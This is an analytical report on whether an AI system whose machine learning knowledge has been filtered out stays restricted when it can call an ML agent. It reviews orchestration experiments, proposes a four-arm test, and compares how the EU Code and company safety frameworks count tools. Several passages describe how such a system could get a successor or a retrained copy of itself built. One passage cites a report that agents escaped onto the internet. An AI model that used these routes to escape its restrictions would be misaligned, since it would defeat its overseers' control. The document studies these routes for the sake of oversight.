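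### Figures from AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have published higher estimates of what AI contributes to AI research, based on their own work. Outsiders can't check most of these figures because they depend on private records and the companies' definitions.

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This share does not directly measure who decided what the code should do. The company's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, comes closer to measuring that. It estimates that Claude "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise the work that counts as led by Claude, and Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to rate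 the work.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can, under human direction, complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. OpenAI made the measurements itself. Help Net Security, a computer security news site, reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

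In both the company reports and the outside tests, AI systems do most of the engineering on a well-defined task, while people choose the task and correct the course. At an AI company, those people are experts in machine learning. A materials-science system that calls an ML agent may lack that expertise, so the company figures probably overstate what the two could achieve on an ambitious project. The figures would be a better guide if the ML agent could also plan the research. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, and one that chose its own research questions would need very little from the system calling it.

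### Calling an ML agent from another program

The benchmark tests show that calling an ML agent is technically simple. Each test is a program that gives the agent a folder and a written task, waits, and collects the result, with no human help needed in between.

Wang and colleagues ran their agents through Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, the command-line coding tools of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Command-line tools take instructions as text, so another program can start them as easily as a person can. Brilliantov and colleagues used OpenCode, an open-source alternative that includes a tool that lets one agent start others and give each its own instructions. MLExpert's harness has a similar tool that passes a question about the data to a second agent and returns only a summary. A materials-science system with such a tool could have another agent build a stability predictor.

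The caller's company can run the agent on its own servers instead of renting it from a provider that might refuse. Brilliantov and colleagues did this with the models they tested, including GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, which they downloaded and ran where no outside operator would see the requests. They also built an optional connection that let the agent search for pretrained models in the public library of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent with that connection and permission to download could find the general model it would need as a starting point for building a successor without access to the caller's weights.

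Brilliantov and colleagues estimated that a typical 24-hour run of the plain session with GLM 5.2 cost about $12 in language-model charges, plus $24 to $85 for the graphics processor. Most of the improvement came in the first five to ten hours, so shorter runs would save money and lose little. A system that ordered fifty models a week, each from a full 24-hour run, would cost its company roughly $1,800 to $4,900 a week, so the company couldn't count on noticing the orders from the bill.

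## Experiments on systems that call stronger ones

MLE-bench and similar tests measure how well a machine learning agent carries out tasks that people have prepared. They don't show whether a caller without machine learning expertise could use the agent well. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which a weaker model calls stronger ones, or in which a model has to plan its work with a set of machine learning tools.

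### A small model that directs larger ones

Su, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ToolOrchestra*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model with 8 billion parameters, to get help from larger models. The trained version, Orchestrator-8B, could search the web, run code and send questions to other models, including GPT-5, which was OpenAI's leading model at the time. It read the result of each call before choosing the next, and could take up to 50 turns on a problem.

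Su and colleagues trained Orchestrator-8B with reinforcement learning. The model earned a reward only for correct answers to practice problems, and the reward was larger for answers that were cheap and quick and that respected the user's preferences about tools. The researchers varied the available tools and their prices from problem to problem so that the model wouldn't learn a fixed routine. They also gave it a short description of each larger model's strengths and weaknesses, written by another language model that had reviewed the larger model's attempts at ten sample tasks.

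The main test was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of PhD-level questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. On the text-only questions, Orchestrator-8B scored 37.1 percent, compared with 35.1 percent for GPT-5 with web search and a code interpreter. Across this exam and a second test, Orchestrator-8B cost an average of about 9 cents per question and GPT-5 about 30 cents.

| Model taking the exam | No tools | Search and code | Search, code and other models |
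|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before this training | 3.2% | 4.7% | 30.6% |
| Orchestrator-8B | Not reported | Not reported | 37.1% |
| GPT-5 | 23.4% | 35.1% | 21.2% |

Most of the small model's improvement came before any training. Being able to call the larger models raised Qwen3-8B's score by about 26 points, and training added another 6.5. The pattern was similar on FRAMES, a test whose questions each draw on several Wikipedia articles. Qwen3-8B scored 26.5 percent with search and code, 68.9 percent once it could also call larger models, and 76.3 percent after training. So a restricted system might gain a lot from an ML agent even if nobody has trained the system to use one.

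The larger models did much of the work, though. GPT-5 with search and code scored 35.1 percent, so sending it every question would have worked better than using the untrained Qwen3-8B. Even Orchestrator-8B, which could also call several other models, beat GPT-5 by only 2 points. The model making the calls still gets the result of the larger models' work.

Su and colleagues also tested Orchestrator-8B with larger models it had not encountered in training. It scored 22.0 percent on the exam, slightly above the 19.8 percent that Claude Opus 4.1, one of the new models, scored with search and code. Orchestrator-8B could therefore use unfamiliar models from their descriptions, but its score depended heavily on which ones it had. Likewise, a restricted system could gain abilities whenever someone upgraded its ML agent, even if the system stayed the same.

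These results may not carry over to a restricted system, for two reasons. First, Su and colleagues did not filter Qwen3-8B's knowledge, which may have included a good deal about machine learning. Its general knowledge probably helped it recognise which questions needed a mathematics model and which needed code. Second, the exam questions were complete when the small model received them, so it could pass them on almost unchanged. To get a stability predictor, a materials-science system has to decide which data to send and how to measure success.

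### How models choose tools without training

Prompting alone led to poor choices of tool. In a pilot study with 300 exam questions, Su and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B and GPT-5 four models to use as tools and told them to get the best results at the lowest cost. Qwen3-8B passed the work to GPT-5 in 73 percent of cases, and GPT-5 called either a copy of itself or the smaller GPT-5-mini in 98 percent. In the main test, GPT-5 relied so heavily on GPT-5-mini that access to other models lowered its score from 35.1 to 21.2 percent.

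Qwen3-8B's habit was expensive, at about 28 cents per question, but it produced strong answers. A caller with a single ML agent could do the same thing without choosing badly, because its strongest tool for building a model would also be its only one. GPT-5's habit made it less accurate. Despite its knowledge, it delegated poorly and scored well below a much weaker model with the same tools.

The pilot also suggests that instructions are a weak way to limit tool use. Both models were told to keep costs low, but they mostly called the more expensive models on the list or models from their own family. A company that wants its materials-science system to order only small predictors would be safer making the ML agent refuse larger projects than telling the system not to request them.

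A weaker model may also be able to improve the software around a stronger one. *BayesFlow* (2026) describes Weak-for-Strong Harnessing, a method in which Nie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model to design workflows for stronger models. The small model learned from both successful and failed designs. Its task was closer to improving a harness than to ordering a component model, but the model was again trained specifically for that task.

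### Planning every call in advance

*AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that tools can be much harder to use when the caller has to specify everything at the start. The study tested language models on 650 office procedures, such as moving information between sales software and a messaging service, with 64 tools available. In one version, the model made a call, read the result, then chose its next call. In the other, it wrote the complete workflow before seeing the actual inputs, and the software ran that workflow without further input from the model.

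Every model did better when it could work step by step than when it had to write the whole workflow first. Scores combined whether the model made the right calls and whether those calls had the right effects. Qwen3-4B, a small model, scored 41.8 percent working step by step and 13.8 percent planning ahead. The gap was much smaller for Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning, which scored about 68 percent and 60 percent. However, working step by step took about 23 times as many calls to the language model.

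According to Liu and colleagues, a major bottleneck in advance planning was specifying how to call each tool and how to pass data from one call to the next. Choosing the right tools was not enough. They let models revise their workflows after seeing how the workflows ran. In the three models they examined in detail, about 93 percent of the improvement came from repairing workflows that were initially invalid. Most of these workflows had errors in details such as the type of an input or a reference to an earlier result.

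These findings are compatible with ToolOrchestra's, since Orchestrator-8B also saw each result before making its next call. Together they suggest that a weak caller can use strong tools if it gets regular feedback, but may struggle to plan a long series of calls alone.

An ML agent removes much of this difficulty because the materials-science system can send it one request in ordinary language instead of planning each step. The difficulty would matter more if the system had to connect several requests. For example, it might need one model to label microscope images, a second to learn from those labels, and a third to combine the results with chemical measurements. A system that couldn't plan this in advance could still request one model at a time and check it before requesting the next.

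Software could detect all the initial faults in the repaired workflows before running anything, and giving the three models only those error messages recovered about three-quarters of the improvement. This kind of feedback wouldn't fix a test set full of near-copies of the training crystals, which would pass every check on format.

Liu and colleagues also found that training on complete workflows improved all five models they trained, by an average of 12 points. A developer could similarly train a restricted caller on examples of good requests to an ML agent. Those examples would probably have to explain why some test sets are misleading and why some measures of success are better than others, which would teach the caller part of the subject the developer had withheld.

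### Machine learning tools without an ML agent

A company might hope to avoid the problem by giving its system a set of machine learning tools instead of an agent. One tool could clean a table of data, and another could train a particular type of model. Language models have been tested in roughly this position on two benchmarks, both of which require the model to plan the machine learning work itself.

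*ML-Tool-Bench* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) gave models 61 tools for 15 Kaggle competitions that use tables of data. A solution typically needed at least 20 tool calls, from loading the data to producing predictions. The paper tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini, both now dated, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Its comparison between ways of organising the work is more useful.

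With ordinary step-by-step planning, the models often failed to produce any valid solution, and GPT-4.1-mini's median position on the competition leaderboards was the zeroth percentile. Chittepu and colleagues got better results by dividing each competition into a sequence of smaller jobs, trying several approaches to each, and showing the model only the tools relevant to the current one. In a comparison on five competitions, hiding the irrelevant tools raised the median share of valid attempts from 30 to 80 percent and the median leaderboard position from the zeroth percentile to the 21st.

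These improvements relied on the researchers' expertise. They used their knowledge of the usual steps in a machine learning project (cleaning the data, preparing its features and then fitting a model) to divide the competitions into jobs. A coding agent assigned tools to each job, and one of the researchers corrected the agent's mistakes. A caller without machine learning knowledge could not make this plan itself, but someone could write the plan into its software.

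Chittepu and colleagues also tested a model that wrote and corrected its own code instead of using the 61 tools. It produced valid solutions more often and ranked higher than any of the tool-based planners. This agrees with the benchmark results on agents that can run commands directly. Brilliantov and colleagues found that even a weaker model, Gemma 4, benefited from being able to run commands, and suggested that fluency with tools matters more than model size in this setting.

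*MLToolBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides 67 diagnostic tools, which can report missing values, check that a program produces output in the right format, or show whether a training run has stopped improving. The model under test still has to interpret this information and edit the code. Yu and colleagues built the tools after studying common failures, such as an agent that switched to a different type of network before checking whether its input data were on a sensible scale.

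The model succeeded if it improved sufficiently on a simple starting program, usually by more than 10 percent. The following results come from 25 tasks similar to those used for training, with ten attempts at each.

| Model | Success without diagnostic tools | Success with diagnostic tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64.8% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 65.2% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.4% | 24.8% |
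| Qwen3-8B after training | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.4% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B after training | 51.2% | 69.2% |

The diagnostic tools gave little or no benefit to models that had not trained with them. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash did slightly worse with the tools, though the declines could be due to chance. Gemini 3.6 Flash did much better, at 74.4 percent, when it also received advice on which tools to use and how to respond to the results, but Yu and colleagues had prepared that advice knowing the solution.

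Training improved the models a lot. They first learned from examples in which Gemini 3.6 Flash solved machine learning tasks with the tools, and then practised on tasks of their own. But the trained Qwen3-8B kept most of its improvement even without the diagnostic tools, so it had apparently learned to do machine learning work more generally. A company that trained its restricted system this way would also give it the expertise it was supposed to lack. The larger Qwen model benefited much more from the tools themselves, which added 18 points after training.

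Yu and colleagues used synthetic tasks, so it isn't clear how well their results would carry over to real projects. But both benchmarks suggest that a user of machine learning tools still has to make many of the decisions that require expertise. An ML agent makes most of those decisions for its caller. A company that needs only a few kinds of predictor might therefore reduce the risk by giving its system a small set of fixed tools instead of an agent, although the system would probably build worse predictors.

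### Callers that lack the relevant knowledge

None of these experiments removed machine learning knowledge from the caller. Research on misuse gives a more general reason for concern. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that a combination of AI models can do harm that none of them could do alone. In the open-book test by O'Brien and colleagues, filtered models could use biology supplied in a passage. However, the researchers designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert with that passage, so the test required much less than writing a good specification would.

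Nobody appears to have published a direct test in which a caller without machine learning knowledge gets access to an ML agent. The filtered models O'Brien and colleagues built would not be suitable as they are, because they lack biology knowledge rather than machine learning knowledge, and the researchers did not train them to follow instructions as an agent must.

### A test with four arms

A direct test would compare four arrangements on the same set of tasks:

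- **A:** the stripped caller, without machine learning knowledge, works alone.
- **B:** the stripped caller can use the ML agent.
- **C:** a full caller, which has machine learning knowledge but is otherwise as similar as possible, can use the ML agent.
- **D:** the ML agent receives the raw task directly, with no caller.

The researchers could then calculate how much of the difference between A and C the stripped caller recovers when it gets the agent:

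recovered share = (B − A) ÷ (C − A)

Suppose each score is the percentage of tasks that end with a model good enough to use. These scores are invented:

| Arrangement | Score |
|---|---|
| A: stripped caller alone | 5 |
| B: stripped caller with ML agent | 35 |
| C: full caller with ML agent | 45 |
| D: ML agent alone | 33 |

The recovered share is (35 − 5) ÷ (45 − 5), or 75 percent. Without machine learning knowledge, the caller could not have completed most of the tasks alone, but the ML agent would have closed three-quarters of the gap between that result and what a knowledgeable caller could do with the same help.

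The agent solved 33 percent of tasks alone and 35 percent with the stripped caller, a gain of only 2 percentage points. The full caller added 12 points. Machine learning knowledge therefore helped the full caller make better requests or check the results, but most of the success in both arrangements came from the agent.

Suppose instead that the agent had scored only 10 percent alone, with the other scores unchanged. The recovered share would still be 75 percent, but the stripped caller would add 25 points. The caller's knowledge of chemistry might be helping it choose the right data or explain what the agent had misunderstood. A company that tested only the agent would badly underestimate what the two could do together.

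If the agent alone scored 33, filtering the caller's training data further would probably achieve little. The company would do better to limit who can call the agent and what the agent will build. If the agent alone scored 10, limiting what information the caller and agent can exchange might also make a large difference.

A high score for D does not show that the caller's access is harmless. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model with a search tool may offer people little extra help because they could use the tool themselves. This is a good argument when the concern is what a person might do. But the developers of a restricted system want to limit what the system itself can do, and its access to the agent defeats that purpose even if a person could have made the same request.

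A caller can also make the agent's results worse. In ToolOrchestra, the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 30.6 percent with access to larger models, while GPT-5 scored 35.1 percent with search and code. An expert caller doesn't guarantee good results either, since GPT-5 did worse than Qwen3-8B when both could call other models. If something similar happened in the four-arm test, C could be lower than B and the recovered share would exceed 100 percent. The researchers should therefore report all four scores along with the share.

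### Making the test informative

The tasks would largely determine what the test could show. Ordinary Kaggle competitions would be a poor choice because their organisers have already done the caller's job of deciding which data to use, what to predict and how to test the predictions. A better task would give the caller only a practical goal, such as finding crystals that remain stable at high temperatures, and a disorganised folder of laboratory records.

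The final scoring should use data that neither the caller nor the agent has seen, including crystal families missing from the folder. The researchers could also score the specifications separately. This would show whether a poor result came from the stripped caller's specification or from the agent's failure to build what was specified.

The stripped and full callers would be hard to match. The most convincing method would be to train two models from scratch on the same amount of text, with machine learning material filtered out for only one. The filtering might also make that model worse at ordinary data analysis, so a low score for B could just mean that the caller was weaker in general. The researchers should test both callers in chemistry, statistics and programming before connecting the agent, and report any differences.

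Both callers would also need to be trained to use tools, and this training could easily restore the stripped caller's knowledge of machine learning. The training examples would therefore have to come from other subjects, such as booking laboratory equipment or searching a chemical database. The researchers should test the stripped caller for that knowledge again afterwards.

The number of attempts needed depends on the size of the gap. The 30-point gap between A and B would be clear after a few dozen independent attempts in each arrangement. Distinguishing the 2-point gap between B and D from chance at the usual 95 percent standard would require more than 4,000 in each. At the price Brilliantov and colleagues estimated for a full 24-hour run, this would cost at least $140,000 per arrangement. A smaller study could still establish that the stripped caller contributed little, but could not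 measure its contribution precisely.

The researchers should give the agent the same computing power and time in every arrangement that includes it. They should also report results separately for each sense of self-improvement. A stripped caller might recover nearly all the ability to order component models but almost none of the ability to get its own weights retrained, and a single average would hide this difference.

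To test whether the caller had regained expertise as well as ability, researchers could disconnect the agent and give the stripped caller new tasks to do alone. Half of the trials would include the code and logs from its earlier projects. If the caller's score rose from 5 to 20 percent with these records but stayed at 5 percent without them, it would have learned to build models from material in its prompt.

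## How safety frameworks and laws count tools

Suppose the company ran the four-arm test and found that its materials-science system could build almost no models alone but could get many built by calling the ML agent. Whether the company calls the system restricted would still depend on its counting rule, which determines which tools to include when judging whether a system has a capability.

Lawmakers and AI developers already use rules for counting tools, but they wrote them for the most capable models, not restricted ones. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to comply with the Act's safety duties. According to the European Commission, the safety part of the Code is relevant only to a limited number of providers of the most advanced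 models.

The other main texts are company policies: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Each describes thresholds, levels of capability that call for stronger precautions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, calls such frameworks a foundation for the AI Act and for the laws on advanced AI in California and New York.

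| Text | What it judges | Tools in tests | Other AI systems | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A general-purpose model, in light of its expected use | A harness and tools like those in expected use | Count as tools that can add to risk | The model's provider |
| OpenAI | Models and some agentic systems | The best available harness | Count if they form part of an agentic system under test | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from an internal safety group |
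| Google DeepMind | Mainly models | A suitable harness, extra computation and other additions | Likely contributors to faster AI research | An internal governance body |
| Anthropic | Models, or the overall rate of AI progress | No fixed list | Count indirectly, if they speed up progress | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |

### Models, systems and rates of progress

The AI Act sets different duties for providers of models and providers of systems. A general-purpose model becomes part of an AI system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The distinction is not absolute, however, because the tools a model can access are among the criteria the Commission uses when deciding whether to designate it as posing systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

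OpenAI defines AI self-improvement as the ability of an AI system to accelerate AI research, including research that increases the system's own capability, but its thresholds refer to a model rather than a system. A model reaches the lower threshold, called High, if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

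The higher threshold, Critical, is fully automated AI research and development. OpenAI would recognise it by either an agent that outperforms human research scientists or a model that produces a generational improvement, like the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months.

Google DeepMind likewise has one threshold for acceleration and another for automation. A model reaches the first if people have used it to accelerate AI development, and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the second if it can do all the work of any Google research team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Google DeepMind counts two versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same original training run.

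Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold applies to a model, even though the company expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". It uses this expectation to argue against the most expensive protection for the weights of a model at the threshold, because a thief would get only part of what had sped up the research.

Anthropic rewrote its policy as version 3.0 in February 2026 and has since revised it several times. Version 3.4, from July, has a threshold for automated research. Anthropic meets it if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress becomes at least twice as fast as in the best extended period without significant help from AI, plausibly because of automated research. Anthropic illustrates doubling with a measure that combines computing power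 and efficiency. If that measure used to grow ninefold in a year, it would now have to grow 81-fold, which is as much as it used to grow in two years.

In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that the threshold refers to progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. The July revision dealt with a harder case, in which AI speeds up research but the rate of progress stays constant because something else is slowing it down. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed in that case, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

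*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic declared the threshold met in a filing for its stock market listing, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic concluded that this model had not met the threshold, but described that assessment as uncertain. Zinner points out that both conclusions can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

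A rate of progress reflects everything that contributes to research, including people, processors and every AI tool. Anthropic therefore doesn't need to decide which tools to count, but it can't easily attribute the rate to any one of them. Outsiders also need a lot of information to check the rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to extensive non-public data when it assessed an earlier Anthropic report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

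This approach would be little help to the company with the materials-science system, because a system that orders crystal predictors, or even a better version of itself, has no measurable effect on the overall pace of AI research.

### Tools in capability tests

OpenAI tries to measure what a determined adversary could get out of a model. It tests with the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, and "the best presently-available scaffolds", its term for harnesses. Because harnesses keep improving, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use.

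Two of OpenAI's other Critical thresholds mention tools. A model can reach the biology threshold if someone can connect it to tools and equipment with which it can produce a dangerous biological agent without human intervention. A "tool-augmented model" can reach the computer security threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. When OpenAI decided in September 2026 that its new model Astra had crossed the security threshold, its *Path to Astra* described what Astra could do "with the right tools and access". By the same reasoning, the materials-science system has the ability to get models built if it can do so with an ML agent. However, OpenAI's self-improvement thresholds don't mention tools.

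Google DeepMind aims to test the systems that people are likely to build with a model, so it adds a harness, extra computation and other aids where appropriate. For machine learning research, it may also use records of how much its own work has sped up. It considers these records informative because it doesn't expect outsiders to put significantly more effort into such research than it does. That assumption is less suitable for restricted systems, because a company that withholds machine learning from its system has little reason to practise using it for that purpose. The company's records would therefore show little speed-up even if the system had the ability.

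Under the EU Code, providers should test a model with a harness and tools equivalent to those it will have in practice, taking into account any planned integration with other systems that they know about. A provider that knows a customer will connect its model to an ML agent should therefore include such an agent in its tests. The tests might not include the agent if the customer connects it later without telling the provider.

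Anthropic leaves the choice of tests open because it thinks the field is moving too quickly to fix them in advance, but it defines one of its thresholds partly by a system's access. It calls for stronger precautions when AI systems have extensive access to sensitive assets, people rely on them heavily, and they have at least a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. In the near term, it is most concerned about systems inside AI companies that could manipulate the training of their successors. Two copies of the same model could fall on different sides of this threshold if only one has the access. The threshold is a better guide to the caller's situation than the automated research threshold, although the materials-science system is far less important to its company than the systems Anthropic has in mind.

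A test can also become outdated when someone adds a tool. OpenAI reapplies its framework when a significant change in a model's deployment, such as a major new feature, makes the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applicable. Connecting an ML agent would seem to qualify. Google DeepMind usually checks for a material increase in capability after further training. The materials-science system could acquire fifty component models without more training, so a company following this schedule would have to detect the change through its monitoring after deployment.

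### Other AI systems as tools

The EU Code is the most explicit about AI systems that use other AI systems. An appendix lists sources of systemic risk, beginning with capabilities such as automating AI research and self-improvement. It also lists features of a model's situation, including its access to computing power and tools, and it counts other AI models and systems as tools. A provider therefore has to consider a model's access to an ML agent when it assesses risk, even if the model scores badly on machine learning by itself. This doesn't make the agent's expertise part of the model's own capabilities.

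OpenAI applies its framework to any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including important agents that it uses only internally. Under this rule, a developer that ran a caller and an ML agent as a single product could test the two together. But if different companies ran them, each could test its own system and miss what the pair could do.

The frameworks cover models that an ML agent produces in less detail. OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a model that it fine-tunes or distils from one below the High threshold, unless it has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. This rule is sensible for a developer watching for dangerous frontier capabilities, since a small modification rarely creates one, but it works badly for a restriction. A successor that an ML agent fine-tuned from an ordinary public model could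 be well below every threshold and still have the knowledge the company withheld from the caller.

### Who answers for the combination

Under the AI Act, each model provider is responsible for its own model. The heaviest duties for complete systems apply to listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and law enforcement. The provider of a high-risk system needs a written agreement with its suppliers of tools and components that gives it the information and technical access it needs to comply. Screening crystals, as in the example, is not on the list, and the Act exempts systems developed and put into service only for scientific research. The providers of the caller's underlying model and the ML agent's model might both have duties, but nobody has a specific duty to assess the two together.

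Each developer's policy covers its own models and deployments. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk assessment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other developers' systems already pose similar risks. A company that connects one developer's model to another developer's agent would have to make its own arrangements.

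Critics have argued that developers have too much freedom to judge themselves. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that in the GPT-5.5 system card, self-improvement was the only one of OpenAI's tracked categories without an external evaluator. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the latest version an improvement but objects that it still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. A company that decided for itself which tools to count would face a similar conflict of interest, because counting fewer tools would let it sell a more capable product as restricted.

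Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*. In May, OpenAI had published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but no tier named for self-improvement. OpenAI (2026) explained that this document shows how its practices align with Californian and European requirements, while the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation.

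### Reaching a capability and staying restricted

All these thresholds are for deciding whether a model or a company has reached a dangerous capability, but a developer that restricts a system needs to know whether it has stayed below a much lower level.

One successful attempt can show that a system has a capability, but a failed attempt may only mean that the testers used the wrong prompt or harness. OpenAI's lower bound is therefore useful for deciding when to add precautions, but a company that wants to call a system restricted needs an upper bound on what the system can do. That bound has to account for tools the system might get later as well as those in the test.

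The frameworks' thresholds are also much higher than the company's. If the materials-science system obtained a successor that made 10 percent fewer errors, the company's restriction would have failed, but the improvement would be far below any framework's threshold. Most of the frameworks might never apply to such a system. Google DeepMind, for example, defines frontier models as those whose general capabilities approach or exceed those of its other models, and a system with deliberately narrow knowledge would probably not qualify.

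The frameworks do include something like a restriction, but as a safeguard for capable models. OpenAI lists "system architecture" among the possible grounds for concluding that a misaligned model is safe, meaning that the model can't cause the harm because its developers have limited its permissions and its channels to the outside world. Google DeepMind similarly lists limits on what a model has the means to do. Both approaches involve checking a system's connections as well as its knowledge. A company with a restricted system would also need to check both.

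### Five counting rules

To compare possible rules, suppose the company wants its materials-science system to be able to order stability predictors, but not a successor or a retrained version of itself. It considers four arrangements:

- **Isolated:** the system has no outside connection, but the company's staff read its reports.
- **Connected:** the system can call an ML agent without limits.
- **Online:** the system has no ML agent but can send messages over the internet.
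- **Metered:** the system can call an ML agent with a computing quota. The agent cannot get the system's weights or past outputs, or download a general model.

The company could count the model alone, the model with the tools the company supplies, everything the system can reach, or only what the caller adds to the ML agent. It could also check limits on requests and resources instead of measuring capability. The table shows whether the company would call the system restricted in each case.

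| Counting rule | Isolated | Connected | Online | Metered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supplied tools | Yes | No | Depends on tests | Depends on tests |
| Everything in reach | No, if a reader can get models built | No | No | No |
| Caller's contribution | Yes | Depends on tests | Depends on tests | Depends on tests |
| Limits on requests and resources | Yes | No | No | Yes |

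The entries in the row for the model alone assume that filtering worked. The verdict for the connected arrangement under the supplied-tools rule assumes that the agent is good enough to retrain a public general model.

### Counting the model alone

Under this rule, the company can connect an ML agent of any strength, because only the calling system's own knowledge matters. The rule takes little work to apply, because the company can test the system on machine learning questions and problems without tools, check whether a little retraining restores the missing knowledge, and repeat these tests only when the weights change.

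Counting the model alone leaves out everything that the harness and tools add. A company that did this would have recorded no improvement when the untrained Qwen3-8B gained access to larger models in ToolOrchestra.

A recent OpenAI proposal has a similar weakness. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes the company's plan for common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity would likewise miss the gain from an ML agent, because calling the agent doesn't change how well the model's own weights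 predict text.

Counting the model without its tools is still a good rule if the company only wanted to keep the system from reasoning about its own training, as long as the ML agent doesn't send machine learning knowledge back.

### Counting the tools that the company supplies

A company that uses this rule tests its system with every tool the company has officially provided. It can allow a calculator, a chemical database and even a weak ML agent, as long as the system and its tools together can't produce a successor. This is closest to how OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models, except that they choose a strong harness, while the company would use the harness its system actually has.

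Testing is more expensive because each new tool may work with the others in ways that nobody has tested. At the price Brilliantov and colleagues estimated for a 24-hour run, forty attempts would cost roughly $1,400 to $3,900. If the system received a new component model every week, repeating the forty attempts each time would cost the company about $75,000 to $200,000 a year. The company could save money by fully testing only tools that can run code, train models or call other AI systems, but it would then rely on having sorted the tools correctly.

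The rule also misses tools and other resources that a system can reach even though the company did not mean to supply them. For example, Fortune reported that OpenAI agents escaped onto the open internet in July 2026 and attacked another company.

### Counting everything in reach

A reach rule avoids that gap by including every resource the system could use, whether or not anyone meant to provide it. Taken strictly, it counts anything that a message from the system can reach, either directly or through other people and programs. Under this version, every system with open communication is unrestricted:

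1. The system can describe a task in words.
2. With open communication, its messages can reach at least one person or program with internet access.
3. That person or program can reach an ML agent, computing power and a general model that anyone can download.
4. The capability closure of all these resources includes component models and a successor.

This argument would apply equally to a weak customer-service chatbot and to the most capable model in the world, regardless of what the system knows about machine learning or even materials science. Even the isolated system fails the rule if someone who reads its reports knows how to use an ML agent. The rule covers every route, but it permits almost nothing and gives the company no reason to prefer one connected system to another.

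A more practical version counts a resource only if it will act on the system's request without a person's approval. It counts an ML agent that starts work automatically but not an engineer who considers each request. This version treats the engineer's judgement as a safeguard, so the company must check that the engineer refuses some requests. It would need to do the same for an ML agent that it regarded as a separate safeguard.

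Even the practical version is expensive to check. The company can use methods such as the take-grant model to trace every route that its recorded permissions allow. But it has to hire security experts or use AI agents to search for routes created by a software flaw or a forgotten password. If they find none, the company has some evidence that the system is contained, but not proof.

### Counting only what the caller adds

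A company might object that anyone can pay to use an ML agent, so the caller should be judged only on what it adds. In the first set of invented results for the four-arm test, the caller and agent together completed 35 percent of tasks, compared with 33 percent for the agent alone. The company would therefore call the caller restricted, even though it has access to an agent that could complete almost as many tasks without it.

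The caller's contribution can help the company decide where to put safeguards. But the rule has a serious flaw as a test of whether the system is restricted, because the result can improve when the danger grows. Suppose next year's ML agent completes 60 percent of the same tasks alone and 61 percent with the caller. The caller's contribution has fallen from 2 percentage points to 1, but the share of tasks the caller can complete with the agent has risen from 35 to 61 percent.

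Developers partly avoid this by comparing their models with a fixed point in the past. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline for help with making biological weapons, and its researchers' work in 2024 as its baseline for help with AI research. Google DeepMind measures how much its models could help misusers compared with a world without generative AI. Against baselines like these, an improvement in outside ML agents would still count as an increase in what the caller can do.

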